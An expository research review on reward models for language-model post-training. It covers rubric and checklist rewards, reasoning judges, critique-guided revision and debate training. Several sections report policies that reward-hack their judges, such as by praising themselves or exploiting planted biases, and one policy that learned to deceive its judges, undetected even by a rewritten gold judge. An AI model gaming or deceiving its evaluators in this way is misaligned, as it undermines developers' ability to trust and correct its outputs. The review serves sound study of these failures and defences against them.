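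## Can critiques give the policy more than one number per answer?

A critic may find the line where a program fails and explain how to fix it, but the judge reduces this to one reward, which GRPO applies to the whole answer. Suppose a policy works through a problem in ten steps and drops a minus sign in step 7. If the solution's advantage is −1, every word gets −1, including those in the six correct steps before the mistake. Correct steps also appear in solutions that succeed, so the penalty on them partly averages out over many samples. Even then, the reward doesn't indicate what step 7 should have contained.

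Developers can try to keep more of the critique's information by scoring each criterion separately, rewarding individual steps, or having the policy rewrite its answer and learn from the new version.

### Rubrics

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, combine a judge's verdicts on the criteria of a rubric in a weighted sum:

r(x, y) = (sum over criteria j of w_j × c_j(x, y)) / (sum of the weights w_j)

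Here c_j is 1 if the answer meets criterion j and 0 if it doesn't. The weights are 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for avoiding a pitfall.

Suppose a user asks whether her father, who takes the blood thinner warfarin, can take ibuprofen for back pain. The table shows scores for three answers on four criteria.

| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C |
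|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warns that the combination raises the risk of bleeding | 1.0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Suggests asking a pharmacist about a safer painkiller | 0.7 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Lists signs of bleeding | 0.3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Avoids telling him to stop the warfarin | 0.9 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Reward | | 0.76 | 0.66 | 0.66 |

Answer B leaves out the most important warning and Answer C gives little besides that warning, yet both score 1.9 out of 2.9. The judge makes four judgements per answer, but the policy receives only one number. Although a rubric can make that number more accurate and easier for a developer to inspect, the number doesn't show which criterion the answer failed.

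Gunjal and colleagues had GPT-4o or o3-mini write 7 to 20 criteria for each prompt, with a reference answer in view. GPT-4o-mini then judged the answers of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen policy during GRPO. In the best version, the judge read all the criteria and gave a single rating, which worked better overall than adding up the criteria with fixed weights. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with grading criteria written by physicians, the resulting policy scored up to 31% higher, in relative terms, than one trained on the judge's plain ratings from 1 to 10. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of multiple-choice science questions, the gain was 7%.

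Part of the gain came from the reference answers. In another test on 1,000 HealthBench prompts, the policy trained on plain ratings scored 23.9%. Showing the judge a reference answer raised the score to 31.7%, and using rubrics written without one raised it to 32.0%. Rubrics written from reference answers raised it to 35.9%, about the same as the 34.8% with human-written rubrics.

GPT-4o-mini also graded the finished policies on HealthBench in the main comparison, so a policy that had learned to exploit GPT-4o-mini's grading mistakes would have scored well. The smaller gain on GPQA-Diamond doesn't have this problem, because the questions have known answers.

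*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) applies a similar idea to ordinary user requests. A model reads several answers of varying quality to a request, lists ways an answer could fail, and turns them into weighted yes-or-no questions. A 72-billion-parameter judge scores each answer from 0 to 100 on each question, and a program checks questions such as "does the response contain the letter R at least three times?" The policy learns by DPO from the 40% of answer pairs that differ most on at least one question, so the separate scores affect which pairs it sees. The weighted total determines which answer in each pair counts as better.

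The table compares policies trained from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with different sources of preferences. The first three tests measure how well a model follows detailed instructions.

| Source of preferences | IFEval | InFoBench | FollowBench | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 77.3 | 78.1 | 71.4 | 33.5 | 51.3 |
| Same judge without a checklist | 75.2 | 76.1 | 70.3 | 28.8 | 51.0 |
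| Skywork scalar reward model | 76.0 | 82.0 | 69.5 | 44.8 | 55.1 |
| Checklists | 78.6 | 84.1 | 75.3 | 36.2 | 54.6 |

Only the checklists improved every score. The same judge did worse without them, so the judge's size can't explain the result. But the paper's title overstates the result, because the Skywork model produced a slightly better policy on Arena-Hard and a much better one on AlpacaEval. The Skywork model was also far more accurate on RewardBench, at 98.1% to 88.5% on reasoning and 93.0% to 71.4% on safety, so accuracy on a fixed benchmark again failed to predict which method would train the better policy.

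In both methods, the models that write and apply the criteria stay fixed. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) train both kinds of model in *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. Their system, Rubric-ARM, has a rubric generator and a judge, both built on Qwen3-8B, and each earns a reward when the judge's verdict on a preference pair matches the label. (EnGRICH also trains a rubric generator, but its rubrics grade the judge's critiques.) The two models train in turns, with one frozen while the other learns. The judge trains first, because an inaccurate judge would give good and bad rubrics almost the same reward. Reversing the order lowered average accuracy from 74.8% to 72.4%.

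One test pair shows what a rubric can add. A user asks whether a thumb war is violent, after a preamble about armed conflict. One rival judge preferred an answer about real wars, and another gave a confused response with no verdict. Rubric-ARM first wrote that the response must address thumb wars, then rejected the answer that didn't. Across all the benchmarks, it scored 74.8%, compared with 70.1% for an earlier system that learned rubrics and judging only by imitation, and 58.9% for the untrained base model. But training doesn't check the rubrics directly, so it can reward a useless rubric when the verdict happens to be right, just as it can reward an unsound critique.

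With GRPO, Rubric-ARM raised a 7-billion-parameter policy's average from 46.8 to 55.4, compared with 52.3 for an RM-R1 judge. The gains include IFEval, which is scored by a program. The judge compared each answer with the policy's own most probable answer, in both orders, so the criteria affected training only through a single reward of 0, 0.5 or 1 per answer.

The *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025) describes how Moonshot AI used the policy as its own judge. The model compares its answers in pairs against general rubrics on clarity, conversation and objectivity, and against human-written criteria for particular tasks. Two further rules, meant to prevent reward hacking, forbid an answer from opening with praise for the user or explaining why it is a good answer. Moonshot AI also keeps training the judge during the run on problems with exact checks, and expects the improvement to carry over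 to tasks without them. Kimi K2 won 85.0% of its comparisons in Arena-Hard's creative writing test, but that result reflects all of its training, so it doesn't show how much the self-judging contributed.

The report acknowledges that the rubrics may lead the model to overstate its certainty, because they penalise hedging and favour decisive answers. Scalar reward models had a similar weakness in the tests on legal advice, but with rubrics a developer can find the cause by reading them.

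### Exploiting a rubric

A policy can exploit a judge that misapplies the criteria, or it can satisfy every criterion with an answer that is bad in some way the rubric doesn't mention. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, studied faulty judges by planting a known fault:

training reward = clean score + 0.5 × (1 if the answer has a certain feature, 0 if not)

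The feature was the use of particular words, a fixed format, a phrase of blessing, or praise for the answer itself. They trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on a set of instructions and a set of medical questions, planting one fault in each run. In six of the eight runs, the training reward kept rising while the clean score stalled or fell. In the other two, the policy may have produced the feature too rarely for training to reinforce it.

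In the runs on instructions, the policy began to exploit the favoured words at about step 116, the format at step 301 and self-praise at step 478. Over the first 60 steps, the words had appeared slightly more often in successful answers than in others, and self-praise much less often. If good answers already tend to contain a word, training makes it more common, and the policy soon learns that the word alone earns a reward. The runs on medical questions followed much the same pattern.

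Training on medical questions with the clean judge raised the policy's HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4. With the judge that had the self-praise fault, the score fell to 36.1. Training on instructions with that fault cut the score on an instruction-following test from 31.7 to 23.7, but the same policy scored highest of the five compared on Arena-Hard, where a language model picks the better answer. A developer who looked only at Arena-Hard would therefore have chosen the policy that praises itself.

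A bonus of 0.5 is large, given that the researchers counted an answer as successful once its clean score passed 0.5. Real biases are probably smaller and harder to separate. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) compared two ordinary judges without planting a bias. GPT-4o-mini agreed with a panel of stronger models on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria, and gpt-oss-120b agreed on 92% of both.

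They tracked the criteria that the training judge had newly accepted since the previous checkpoint and measured the share that all three panel members rejected. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With gpt-oss-120b, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend. On HealthBench, the policy trained with GPT-4o-mini peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the policy trained with gpt-oss-120b was still improving at the end. Gunjal and colleagues also used GPT-4o-mini as the judge for both training and evaluation, which is a reason to treat their 31% with caution.

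The two judges made the same kinds of mistakes in nearly the same proportions. They accepted an answer that met only part of a compound criterion, gave credit for a claim that the answer never stated, or accepted a mention of the general topic in place of the specific point. In the warfarin example, a judge might accept "ibuprofen can have side effects" as a warning about bleeding. Splitting compound criteria into single ones, as the checklist method already tries to do, should remove some of these mistakes.

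A better judge can't make up for criteria missing from the rubric. An answer to the warfarin question could meet all four criteria, add a false claim about the dose, and still earn the full reward of 1. Even with the stronger judge, Mahmoud and colleagues found that panel models preferred the trained policy when they used the rubric and the untrained model when they didn't. The trained policy's answers were more complete, but less accurate, less concise and less relevant. Most of the criteria rewarded answers for including something, so adding material reliably raised the score.

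Researchers proposed two remedies later in 2026. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) removes a random subset of criteria at every step, so the rubric keeps changing during training. This makes any particular criterion harder to exploit, but it can't add criteria that the rubric lacks. *RubricArmor* (2026) instead repairs the rubrics before training.

### Rewarding single steps

The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) points out that even an exact check on the final answer doesn't assess how the policy reached it. If a critique locates a dropped minus sign in step 7, the developer could give steps 1 to 6 a positive advantage and step 7 a negative one. The policy would then receive a number for every step. The developer would still have to decide what advantage to give steps 8 to 10, which may follow correctly from the error in step 7.

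*Stepwise Think-Critique* (Xu, Lan and colleagues, 2025) tested this on mathematics with a 1.5-billion-parameter model. The model writes a step, then a short critique of that step with a mark of 1 or 0, then the next step. It first learned the format from about 5,000 solutions with critiques by GPT-5. During reinforcement learning, it earned one reward if its final answer was correct and another if its last critique judged that answer correctly. The second reward applied only to the words of the critiques. Nobody checked the marks on earlier steps during this stage, so the model had to learn to judge those steps from the verdict on the final answer.

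The critique reward made the model much better at finding its own mistakes. It flagged 57.3% of wrong steps, compared with 31.6% when trained without this reward. But it also accepted fewer of the correct steps, 85.1% instead of 93.9%. GPT-5-mini supplied the labels for these figures.

The researchers then used the marks as rewards for the steps. The share of problems the model solved in one attempt rose from 48.4% to 49.6%, but the share it solved in at least one of eight attempts fell from 67.6% to 67.1%. They concluded that their version gave no robust gain. They had run the training only once, so differences this small could easily be noise.

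One possible explanation, based on the published counts, is the critic's false alarms. Most steps are correct, so even a modest false-alarm rate means many correct steps are marked wrong. About half of the steps that the critic marked wrong were correct according to GPT-5-mini, so a policy trained on these marks is penalized for a good step about as often as for a bad one. The formula also blurs the location of the error, because a step's extra advantage is a sum over the marks of later steps. A correct step that comes before several wrong ones therefore gets a penalty, and a long series of easy, correct steps can earn more than a short one. A more accurate critic or a different formula might do better.

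### Learning from revised answers

A critique can also show the policy what to write instead. The policy revises its answer using the critique, and training then makes the better version more probable. This gives the policy much more information than a single score, because every word of a successful revision is an example of what it could have written.

In *Critique-GRPO* (2025), the policy learns from both its first attempts and its critique-guided revisions. This helps most when all the first attempts fail, because a successful revision then lets the policy learn from a problem that was too hard for it, as in EnGRICH's training of judges.

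The policy wrote the revision with the critique in its context but must later produce a similar answer without one. Given the prompt alone, some of the revision's words may be very improbable, and an ordinary update does little to raise their probability. *Critique-GRPO* therefore gives extra weight to the improbable parts of correct revisions.

The critic can learn from revisions too. A natural reward for a critique is 1 if the revised answer is correct and 0 if it isn't, which doesn't require labeled critiques. But Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025) found in *Critique-RL* that this reward alone produced overly cautious critics. On school arithmetic, the critics learned to leave correct answers alone but hardly improved at getting wrong ones fixed.

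They also tried a reward of 1 for turning a wrong answer into a right one and only 0.2 for keeping a right answer right, which made the critics too aggressive. To see why, suppose an objection to a wrong answer leads to a correct revision half the time, and an objection to a right answer spoils it 30% of the time. To get as many correct answers as possible, the critic should object when the chance of an error is above 37.5%. With the 0.2 reward, objecting increases the critic's expected reward whenever that chance is above about 11%.

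With each of these rewards, the critics got better at judging either right or wrong first answers, but worse at judging the other kind. Xi and colleagues therefore trained the critic in two stages. In the first, it earns a reward only for judging correctly whether the first answer is right. In the second, it earns a reward when the revision is correct, while a smaller reward for the verdict and a KL penalty preserve what it learned in the first stage. For Qwen2.5-7B, they report gains of 9.02% on tasks like those in training and 5.70% on other tasks. *RefCritic* (2025) also trains a critic, one that reasons at length, with rewards for both its verdict on a solution and the accuracy of the policy's revisions.

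A policy may improve its answer just from being asked to try again, so a better second answer doesn't prove that the critique was useful. *Reward Engine* (2026) cites work by Stechly and colleagues, which found that prompting a model again can account for gains that researchers had credited to critique. A fair test would also give the same policy a second attempt without a critique, or with a critique of a different answer.

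Most of the evidence on step rewards and revisions comes from mathematics, where a program can compare the final answer with a known one. Both stages of *Critique-RL* depend on that comparison, first to grade the critic's verdict and then to grade the revision. For medical advice or a short story, another language model would have to do the grading, and the critic could then be rewarded for steering the policy towards answers the grading model overrates.

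## Do reward models that reason train better policies?

Reasoning makes most judges more accurate on fixed test pairs, and developers already rely on it. Nvidia trained a 235-billion-parameter reasoning model as the judge for *Nemotron 3 Nano*, citing evidence that such judges generalise better than scalar models and reduce the risk of reward hacking. But a judge's accuracy on fixed pairs does not reliably predict how well it trains a policy. Two experiments in 2026 compared reasoning and answer-only judges by using them to train policies, with opposite results.

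In March, Liu and colleagues at Meta and Yale reported better results with reasoning judges. Their judges gave expected scores from 0 to 9. In October, *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, by Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, reported that answer-only judges usually trained the higher-rated policies. Both teams used Gao and colleagues' design, in which a gold judge labels the training data for smaller judges and later scores the policies.

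| | Liu and colleagues | Raychev and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Task | General instructions | Short stories |
| Gold judge | gpt-oss-120b, which reasons at length | Answer-only Qwen3-32B, fine-tuned on Reddit votes |
| Smaller judges | Qwen3, 1.7 to 14 billion parameters | Qwen3, 0.6 to 14 billion parameters |
| Training of reasoning judges | Imitating the gold judge's reasoning, then GRPO | GRPO on verdicts only |
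| Judge's output | A score from 0 to 9 | The better of two stories |
| Policies | Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3-4B | Qwen3, 0.6 to 8 billion parameters |
| Policy training | GRPO, up to 1,200 steps | Online DPO, about 460 steps |
| Judges behind the higher-rated policies | Reasoning | Answer-only, in 7 of 8 settings |

In online DPO, the current policy generates two answers to a prompt, the judge picks the better one, and the DPO loss updates the policy on that pair.

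### General instructions and a gold judge that reasons

The gold judge in Liu and colleagues' experiment supplied about 164,000 scored answers. The answer-only judges learned to predict the scores. The reasoning judges learned to reproduce the gold judge's reasoning as well, a method known as distillation. They then trained with GRPO, with a reward of −1 for an invalid score and otherwise

1 − (predicted score − gold score)² / 81

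A judge that gives a score of 6 when the gold judge gave 9 receives a reward of 0.89. This second stage mostly improved formatting, cutting the share of malformed outputs from 5–10% to below 1%.

Every policy trained with an answer-only judge ended in severe reward hacking. Most reached the maximum score of 9 from their own judge while their scores from the gold judge fell. With larger judges, the gold scores peaked higher and fell later, but even the 14-billion-parameter judge did not prevent the fall. KL penalties at four strengths from 0.001 to 0.1 did not prevent it either.

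Policies trained with distilled reasoning judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters also approached the maximum score from their own judges, but this time the gold judge's scores rose too, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then steeply. When the researchers read answers from one of the best-scoring policies, they found that it had learned to deceive its judges instead of doing what users asked. The gold judge still missed this deception after the researchers rewrote the judge's instructions to target it. On the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, with GPT-4.1 as the judge, this 8-billion-parameter policy scored 89.6%, above the 85.2% for Google's Gemini 2.5.

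The gold judge's high scores are therefore not evidence of good answers. Policies trained with answer-only judges learned to give answers that only the training judge overrated. Those trained with distilled reasoning judges learned to give answers that the gold judge overrated too. One likely reason is that a judge that learns to copy the gold judge's reasoning also learns to miss the same flaws.

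Some of the earlier gains may have been real, since the published example of deception comes from step 1,100. With judges of only 1.7 billion parameters, the reasoning version also led to a higher peak in the gold judge's scores, and a milder decline afterwards, than the answer-only version.

### What distillation changed

Liu and colleagues then varied how they built the judges. The table shows how well each judge agreed with the gold judge, where 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

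| Judge | Agreement | Result for the policies |
|---|---|---|
| Answer-only, 14B | 87.8 | Reward hacking |
| Answer-only, 14B, with the gold judge's rubrics | 89.7 | Reward hacking |
| Reasoning, GRPO only, 4B | 85.1 | Reward hacking |
| Reasoning, GRPO only, 8B | 86.0 | Reward hacking |
| Distilled reasoning, 8B, about 43 tokens | 79.9 | Reward hacking |
| Distilled reasoning, 8B, about 200 tokens | 86.0 | Better than with 43 tokens, worse than with 982 |
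| Distilled reasoning, 8B, about 982 tokens | 89.3 | High gold scores |
| Distilled reasoning, 4B, long | 85.9 | High gold scores |

Policies still hacked the judges trained with GRPO and no distillation, even though those judges also wrote out their reasoning. A judge's agreement with the gold judge on fixed answers also didn't predict how well its policies would score. The 8-billion-parameter judge trained only with GRPO agreed with the gold judge as often as the distilled 4-billion-parameter judge, but only policies trained with the distilled judge scored well with the gold judge.

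The gold judge wrote the rubrics, with a separate set for each prompt. They raised an untrained 14-billion-parameter judge's agreement from 41.7 to 60.9, but added only 1.9 points after the judge was trained. The trained judge with rubrics had the highest agreement in the table, but policies trained against it still hacked it. Unlike distillation, the rubrics gave the judge no examples of how the gold judge weighs an answer.

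Longer reasoning helped, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of extra computation. The researchers lengthened the judges' reasoning by having them imitate longer reasoning from the gold judge, so a judge that wrote 982 tokens had also been shown much more of how the gold judge reached its scores than one that wrote 43.

### Stories and an answer-only gold judge

Raychev and colleagues made their gold judge by fine-tuning Qwen3-32B on 21,000 pairs of Reddit stories, treating the story with more votes as the better one. It agreed with the votes on 79% of new pairs. It then labelled about 22,000 more pairs to train the smaller judges. At every size, the reasoning judge matched the gold judge's labels more often than the answer-only judge did.

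The researchers also gave the reasoning judges a bonus for judging a pair correctly in both orders, but later showed that the bonus had no effect because GRPO's division by the standard deviation cancelled it.

During policy training, the judge read each pair of stories in both orders, and the program discarded pairs whose two verdicts cancelled out. Every 10 steps, the gold judge compared stories from the current policy with others, and the researchers turned the results into Elo ratings. The table compares the highest ratings policies reached with the two kinds of judge. A positive number favours the answer-only judge.

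| Policy | Judge | Difference in peak Elo | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 4B | −35 | −134 to 49 |
| 1.7B | 4B | 113 | 43 to 176 |
| 4B | 0.6B | 41 | −32 to 104 |
| 4B | 1.7B | 145 | 104 to 239 |
| 4B | 4B | 135 | 49 to 241 |
| 4B | 8B | 41 | −67 to 143 |
| 4B | 14B | 269 | 128 to 488 |
| 8B | 4B | 302 | 158 to 573 |

The average difference is 126 points, so the gold judge would prefer a story from the answer-only judge's policy about 67% of the time. Five of the eight intervals lie entirely above zero. But the intervals cover only uncertainty about the gold judge's comparisons. The researchers trained one policy per setting with each kind of judge, so a second run might give different results.

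Policies trained with reasoning judges also declined more after their peaks, by 130 points on average compared with 60. In one run with a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge, the policy's gold rating fell from 803 at step 320 to 501 at step 460, while the rating from its own judge kept rising. The 8-billion-parameter policy, also trained with a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge, peaked much earlier, at about step 130.

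Choosing the most accurate version of a reasoning judge doesn't always produce the best policy. A 4-billion-parameter judge was right on 79.2% of the test pairs after 250 training steps and 82.3% after 300, but the 250-step version trained the better policy. This single comparison can't show that judges generally become less useful for training policies late in their own training.

Training with larger judges mostly produced better policies, even when the judge was larger than the policy. A 4-billion-parameter policy peaked at 1,719 with a 14-billion-parameter answer-only judge and at 1,488 with a 4-billion-parameter one. Among reasoning judges, however, the 8-billion-parameter version did slightly better than the 14-billion-parameter one (1,507 against 1,451). Liu and colleagues also saw higher peaks with larger answer-only judges, but their policies eventually hacked every judge.

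### How far to trust the gold ratings

Policies with high ratings did not always write varied stories. When the policy and judge both had 4 billion parameters, the best policy trained with the answer-only judge opened 94% of its stories with the same line.

Raychev and colleagues checked their main result with a different judge, Qwen3-235B. In 80 pairs of stories written by 4-billion-parameter policies, it preferred the story from the policy trained with the answer-only judge 42 times (52.5%, with an interval from 42% to 63%). The check therefore doesn't establish which kind of judge trained the better policies. The policies trained with answer-only judges won 17 of 40 comparisons when the training judges had 4 billion parameters and 25 of 40 when they had 14 billion.

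The check raises doubts about the size of the advantage. If Qwen3-235B had shared the gold judge's preferences, we would expect about 60 wins out of 80, based on the Elo differences for these two settings. The second judge followed different instructions and saw each pair in only one order, which may explain some of the shortfall. It was also another answer-only Qwen3 model, so the check was not very independent.

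### Why the two experiments disagree

Differences in how the judges were trained explain much of the conflict. Raychev and colleagues trained their reasoning judges on verdicts alone, and policies hacked them. Policies also hacked the reasoning judges that Liu and colleagues trained without distillation. So when the judges were similar, reasoning didn't prevent reward hacking in either experiment. The results could still differ on whether such judges are worse than answer-only ones, because Liu and colleagues didn't rank the two kinds.

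Training on verdicts alone made unsound critiques more common in the judges that Lai and colleagues studied. The same may have happened to the reasoning judges in the story experiment, but nobody has assessed their critiques.

Raychev and colleagues tried distillation on a judge with 4 billion parameters. Its accuracy reached only 64.7%, compared with 83.2% for GRPO, so they did not use distillation in their main experiment. But the distilled judge imitated the reasoning of an ordinary Qwen3-32B, which had not learned the gold judge's preferences. The gold judge gave only verdicts, so it had no reasoning to imitate.

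The type of gold judge may therefore matter too. In each experiment, the gold judge gave higher ratings to policies trained by judges of its own type, reasoning or answer-only. Raychev and colleagues suggest that fine-tuned judges may fall back on the original model's preferences when they read unfamiliar stories. If so, an answer-only gold judge and answer-only training judges could share preferences that people don't have. They did not test this. Matching the gold judge's type is not enough, however, because Liu and colleagues' GRPO-only judges reasoned as their gold judge did and still failed.

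*Rubric Dropout* argues that a fixed bias can't make the gold score fall while the training reward rises, because it moves all of a judge's scores by the same amount. A constant dislike of one policy's style would therefore not explain the drop from 803 to 501, but a bias towards certain kinds of stories might, because its effect can grow as the policy writes more or fewer of them. Scoring both experiments' policies with a reasoning gold judge, an answer-only gold judge and human readers would help separate these possibilities.

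The difference in task is a weaker explanation. Reasoning might help more with instructions than with stories, because instructions often contain requirements a judge can check. But the reasoning judges in the story experiment were more accurate on human-written stories at every size, and lost their advantage only when judging the policies' own stories.

The choice of algorithm could also matter, because online DPO uses only the judge's ranking, whereas GRPO with scores is also affected by reward variance. Liu and colleagues tested part of this difference by training 8-billion-parameter judges to compare pairs of answers and using each answer's win rate within its GRPO group as the reward. The reasoning judge was again more accurate than the non-reasoning one (94.8% against 90.0%), and only the policy trained with it scored well with the gold judge, though that policy had again learned to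 deceive judges. Comparisons therefore gave the same result as scores, but nobody has run the same judges with both GRPO and online DPO.

Training length also differed. The story policies wrote about 177,000 stories over 460 steps, whereas the steep rise in gold scores in Liu and colleagues' runs began only after at least 700,000 answers. The story experiment may have ended before its policies could find similar ways to deceive the judges.

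Judge training is the best supported of these explanations, because changing it reversed the outcome within a single experiment. Neither experiment shows that reasoning judges train policies that people would prefer, because the gold judge in the first was deceived and another model did not clearly agree with the judge in the second.

### Solving the problem before judging the answer

The content of a judge's reasoning may matter more than its length. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026), Qwen3-4B answered school arithmetic problems, judged its own answers and learned from the verdicts by DPO. The answer format left no room for intermediate steps, which kept accuracy low. Training raised the share of answers the judge accepted from 72% to 94%, but the share that were correct stayed at about 20%.

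Judges from other model families accepted many of the same wrong answers. Even when judges from three families all had to approve an answer, 55% of the wrong ones passed. The judges all tended to accept answers that looked plausible.

Telling the judge to recompute the answer did not solve the problem, since it still accepted 71.9% of wrong answers. When the judge had to commit to its own answer before using the one under review, it accepted only 1.2%. Zhou explains this with a simple bound. If the judge solves the problem independently and accepts only an exact match, it can approve a wrong answer only by making the same mistake itself. Therefore

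share of wrong answers approved ≤ 1 − judge's accuracy on those problems

The limit in this experiment was about 7%. The judge that was only told to recompute exceeded it tenfold, which means the answer under review was influencing its calculation. When Zhou used the commit-first judge as the training reward, it approved no wrong answers during the run.

The method works only for questions with one short answer. A judge of creative writing can't grade a story by checking whether it exactly matches the judge's own attempt, because two good stories will almost never match.

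### The judge's ability and its lead over the policy

If a policy improves while its judge stays the same, the judge's lead over the policy shrinks. This narrowing gap could speed up reward hacking, or the pace of hacking could depend mainly on how good the judge is. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, tried to separate these two explanations by pairing policies and judges of different sizes.

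The policies had 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters and trained with GRPO on school arithmetic. The judges saw no reference answer and gave a yes-or-no verdict without reasoning. For each of 12 pairings, Wang measured the judge's AUC on the starting policy's solutions, which is the probability that it scores a random correct solution above a random wrong one. The capability gap was

log(AUC / (1 − AUC)) − log(policy accuracy / (1 − policy accuracy))

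To measure hacking, he compared F, the share of wrong answers that the judge approved during training, with F₀, the share it had approved at the start:

depth of hacking = (F − F₀) / (1 − F₀)

For example, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge at first approved 16% of the smaller policy's wrong answers and later 47%. The depth is (0.47 − 0.16) / 0.84, or 0.37.

Two comparisons, chosen before the relevant runs, gave evidence against the gap explanation. The table shows the number of steps before the depth reached 0.5 and the average depth over steps 101 to 150.

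| Policy | Qwen judge | Capability gap | Steps to a depth of 0.5 | Later depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 3B | 2.40 | 26 | 0.82 |
| 1.5B | 7B | 1.49 | 90 | 0.41 |
| 0.5B | 1.5B | 1.76 | 19 | 0.98 |
| 1.5B | 3B | 0.99 | 37 | 0.65 |

The first two rows form one comparison and the last two the other. In both, the stronger judge, in the second row, took two to three and a half times as long to hack, despite its smaller lead over the policy. If a wide gap protected the judge, hacking should have taken longer in the first row.

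Across all 12 pairings, judges with a higher AUC tended to be hacked less deeply later (correlation −0.69). This AUC is measured on answers from the policy that the judge will train, unlike accuracy on a standard benchmark. The depth of hacking depended on the judge's size within each model family, but also on the family itself. Among judges with 7 to 8 billion parameters, the depth was 0.37 for Qwen, 0.67 for Llama and 0.85 for OLMo.

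The policies gained little from this training. No pairing raised average accuracy on new problems by more than four percentage points at any evaluation, and with the weakest OLMo judge, accuracy fell from 33% to 2%. Using an exact check as the reward raised the larger policy's accuracy by 5.4 points, which suggests that the judges had limited its gains. The smaller policy showed no clear gain even with the exact check.

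Twelve pairings are too few to separate statistically the effect of the judge's ability from the effect of the gap between judge and policy. Only one judge was smaller than its policy, and it solved the problems about as well as the policy did. The results therefore provide little evidence about policies that are clearly more capable than their judges, and no direct evidence about judges that reason.

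### Predicting which flaw a policy will exploit

A judge can have a serious flaw that training never exposes, because the policy never writes the kind of answer that would exploit it. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, combined the two conditions in a measure called exposure:

exposure = how often the policy produces a pattern × how often the judge wrongly accepts it

Suppose a policy writes 256 answers per step. A pattern that appears in 4% of them and fools the judge 10% of the time earns about one reward per step. A pattern that appears in 1% but fools the judge 90% of the time earns about 2.3. The second pattern should therefore spread first, even though it starts out less common.

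Lyu and colleagues tested the measure on mathematics problems with a 1.5-billion-parameter policy and seven judges, which compared each answer with a reference. They studied 14 known kinds of worthless answer that some judges accept. The policy almost never wrote these on its own, so the researchers added them to its fine-tuning data in different proportions before running GRPO.

A pattern began to spread in 12 of the 36 main runs, and each time it was the pattern with the highest exposure. The pattern the judge accepted most often spread first in only 6 of those 12 runs, and the pattern the policy produced most often spread first in only 2.

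The researchers also tested how well different measures separated exploited patterns from the rest across the 24 runs with their four main judges. A score of 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 is chance. Exposure scored 0.974, the judge's rate of false approvals 0.937 and its ordinary accuracy 0.379. Accuracy scored below chance because the policy exploited some accurate judges more than less accurate ones. For example, a judge with 97.9% accuracy failed in all three of its runs on hard problems, while the model it was fine-tuned from, with 93.3% accuracy, failed in one of three.

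In six further runs, Lyu and colleagues added only two patterns, which made up 3% to 3.8% of the fine-tuning data. They chose pairs for which exposure disagreed with one of its two components, and recorded their predictions before training. In all six runs, exposure correctly predicted which pattern would spread first and the range of steps in which it would spread. Exposure does not predict what happens afterwards, and in three runs the other pattern later took over because the judge accepted it more often.

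All the exploitation in the main runs occurred on hard problems. GRPO gives a rewarded answer in a group of eight an advantage of

√(7(1 − q) / (8q))

where q is the share of the group that the judge accepts. If it accepts 20%, the advantage is 1.87, but if it accepts 64%, the advantage is only 0.70. On a hard problem, a worthless answer that fools the judge is often one of the few to earn a reward, so each success changes the policy more.

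A developer could use exposure to decide which flaws to fix before training, but only for patterns that are already on the list and that the starting policy produces often enough to appear in a sample. The deception in Liu and colleagues' experiment probably became common only after 700 or more steps, so an audit of the starting policy might well have missed it.

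## Does training a critic against the policy prevent reward hacking?

An audit before training cannot catch every flaw that a policy will find later. Debate training, which Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, adds a critic that argues against the policy's answers and keeps training as they change. In August 2026, a team at Google DeepMind reported that this method kept a policy from hacking a weak judge on mathematics problems, but only after the team limited how much the critic could write.

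### The game

One model answers a question, and the critic argues that the answer is wrong. A judge, whose weights stay fixed throughout training, reads both and gives a verdict. If the answerer earns a reward of r, the critic earns 1 − r.

In the DeepMind experiment reported in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) sampled the judge's verdict eight times and used each side's share of the votes as its reward. If six of the eight votes favour the answerer, the answerer gets 0.75 and the critic gets 0.25. If another critique of the same solution leaves the answerer with only three votes, the critic gets 0.625 whether or not that critique is true, so training makes critiques like it more likely.

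The answerer's incentive to be correct depends on how many more votes a correct answer gets than a wrong one. The table gives invented examples.

| Situation | Votes for a correct answer | Votes for a wrong answer | Extra reward for being correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| No critic, and wrong answers look convincing | 8 | 7 | 0.125 |
| The critic exposes real errors | 7 | 2 | 0.625 |
| The critic makes the judge suspicious of everything | 3 | 1 | 0.25 |
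| The critic wins every time | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the third case, the judge rejects most correct answers, yet the policy's incentive to be correct is twice as strong as it was without a critic. A policy can therefore improve while the judge's verdicts get worse. In the last case, the policy learns nothing.

### Why a critic that learns might help

A policy can keep using a trick that fools a fixed judge, but a critic that is still being trained loses reward each time the trick works. Suppose the trick wins the answerer all eight votes at first, so the critic earns nothing. If the critic then points out the trick and the answerer gets only two votes, the critic earns 0.75. The more often the policy uses the trick, the more chances the critic has to learn to point it out. In the terms Lyu and colleagues used to predict which flaws a policy exploits, the critic should lower the judge's rate of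 false approvals for the patterns the policy produces most often.

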